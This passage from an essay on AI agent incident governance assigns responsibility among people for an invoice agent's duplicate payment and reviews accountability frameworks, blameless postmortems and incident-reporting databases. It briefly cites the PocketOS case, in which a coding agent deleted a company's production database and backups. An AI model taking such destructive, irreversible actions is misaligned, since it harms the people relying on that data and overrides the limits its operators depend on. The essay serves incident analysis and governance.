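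The reviewer had the broadest duty to check but the least means of doing so. The operator did somewhat worse than the reviewer, since a competent colleague who knew about resent invoices would probably have mentioned them in the prompt. The finance manager deserves the strongest criticism, because he or she knew about the review time, could change it and was responsible for payment controls.

Responsibility for the ledger copy is harder to assign. The IT manager knew that the copy updated monthly and the finance manager knew that payments depended on it, but neither knew both. A clerk would have used the live ledger, so nobody would have needed to put those two facts together. Whoever approved the agent's first payments should have asked how recent its information was.

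Different facts would change these judgments. If the IT manager had emailed a warning about the monthly updates and the finance manager had ignored it, the finance manager's conduct would be closer to recklessness. If the vendor had advertised duplicate detection, it would deserve more of the blame, regardless of what its contract required it to pay.

### Who should answer for an agent?

Wiles and colleagues, who ran the experiment with AI-employee labels, recommended naming an accountable person for each agent. Official guidance has moved in a similar direction. In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA launched a framework that the law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), calls the first designed specifically for agents. IMDA advises tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Of these, only a human user is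 a single person who can answer for the agent. If the invoice agent belongs to "accounts payable", everyone there may assume a colleague is watching it.

A named person can also become a scapegoat. If the company names the operator as the agent's owner but lets the finance manager keep control of the limit and the review time, it has created a moral crumple zone in advance. The usual reply is that the role must come with authority and time. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* describes people who decide which actions an agent may take, enforce those limits and review exceptions, without approving every routine command. An operator who accepts the role should therefore be able to stop the agent without permission, refuse a higher limit and spend part of the working day on supervision. Still, an owner who pauses payments will annoy suppliers and perhaps the boss, so formal authority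 helps only if managers support its use.

Another proposal is to hold responsible the manager who grants an agent its authority. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. IMDA suggests that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that companies should record each delegation. That limit on authority would not have prevented the duplicate, because the finance manager could personally release 50,000 dollars.

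Setting a low payment limit takes very little technical knowledge, even if a manager who approves dozens of agents cannot know how each one reads a ledger and may end up signing forms as quickly as the reviewer approves payments.

The vendor could share responsibility, since it controls parts of the agent that no customer can inspect. IMDA tells companies to settle obligations in their contracts, request logs of tool use, and reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* proposes contract terms for outside evaluators that set deadlines for reporting incidents and require evidence to be preserved for a joint investigation. Similar terms would suit a payment agent, but a small customer may not be able to negotiate them. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability, especially for the developers of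 the underlying models. If they share responsibility, the vendor can blame the prompt while the customer blames the model.

Some would hold only the deploying company responsible. This suits outsiders such as the printing firm, which should not have to work out who wrote a prompt. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. Inside the company, though, this approach may mean that shareholders lose 48,000 dollars and nobody has to explain why. The directors could charge the loss to the finance department's budget, which would at least give its manager a reason to examine the limit.

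These proposals can work together. The company can answer to outsiders, the finance manager to the directors for the limit and review time, the agent's owner for its daily operation, and the vendor for the features it advertised. This division still leaves gaps, such as who answers for how recent the ledger was, so the person who approves the restart should sign for anything that nobody else has taken on.

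### Keeping the review apart from discipline

A blameless postmortem depends on people volunteering what they did, so the company should decide about discipline separately. One way is to have internal audit run the review and a different manager consider discipline. That manager could use logs and emails, but not what people volunteered in the review unless they lied or meant to cause harm. The finance manager set both the limit and the review time, so they shouldn't run either process.

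Aviation has precedents for protecting people who report, such as the Danish law for air traffic controllers. Pustozerova and colleagues cite a later EU regulation that makes some aviation reports compulsory but also requires just culture and the removal of identifying details.

Voluntary accounts matter with AI, too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. In the invoice case, a clerk noticed the duplicate.

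The separation is never complete. In a small department, everyone will know who set the limit, even if the review mentions only "the payment limit". The printing firm's lawyer might also obtain the review in court. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully.

The company can hold people accountable without disciplining them for the original error. The finance manager would have to explain the limit to the directors and finish the assigned action by April 10. If the manager ignores that deadline and another duplicate gets through, discipline is much easier to justify, because by then the manager knows the risk, has agreed to the remedy and has the authority to carry it out. The same applies to the operator and the IT manager, but only for the actions they control.

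### Reporting to shared databases

A company that keeps its review private can at best prevent its own errors from recurring. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, accepts submissions about harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. According to Ezell and colleagues, neither systematically collects the logs and system details needed for a causal analysis.

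The AI Incident Database and the OECD both cover the PocketOS deletion. One report in the AI Incident Database, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), is a news article that predates Railway's recovery of the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has an AI-generated summary that attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". It also lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS's customers rent out cars. Someone deciding how to configure an access token would learn more from Railway's account than from either of these.

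*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed catalog of 487 public records involving agents. Ninety-two were safety failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of those caused real harm. The researchers checked each record against a source and marked missing facts as missing. Too few sources described the agent's tool privileges or the size of the financial loss to analyze either, and both are among the most important facts in the invoice case. The researchers also warn that the catalog cannot show how often agents fail.

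In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 members include Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a confidential exchange. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as focused on learning rather than blame, and gives NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system as an example. Members would send a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also preserve prompts, commands and permissions. The draft gives no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. It concentrates on security incidents, so a duplicate payment would probably fall outside it.

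European law also sets a high threshold for reporting. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or violations of fundamental rights, usually within 15 days. A payment of 48,000 dollars to the wrong account would be unlikely to qualify as a serious incident, and a near miss would not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists both early warning and accountability as aims of reporting.

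In May 2026, cyber agencies from five countries published more general advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend that companies define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the invoice agent should not have been able to release 50,000 dollars.

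Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. The company can start its own collection, because every real duplicate payment its new software check holds is a near miss. Staff could record what the agent searched and why it missed the earlier payment, then send the vendor the examples with supplier names removed. No money is lost in these cases, so the operator has less reason to keep quiet about the prompt, and the manager has less reason to look for someone to blame.
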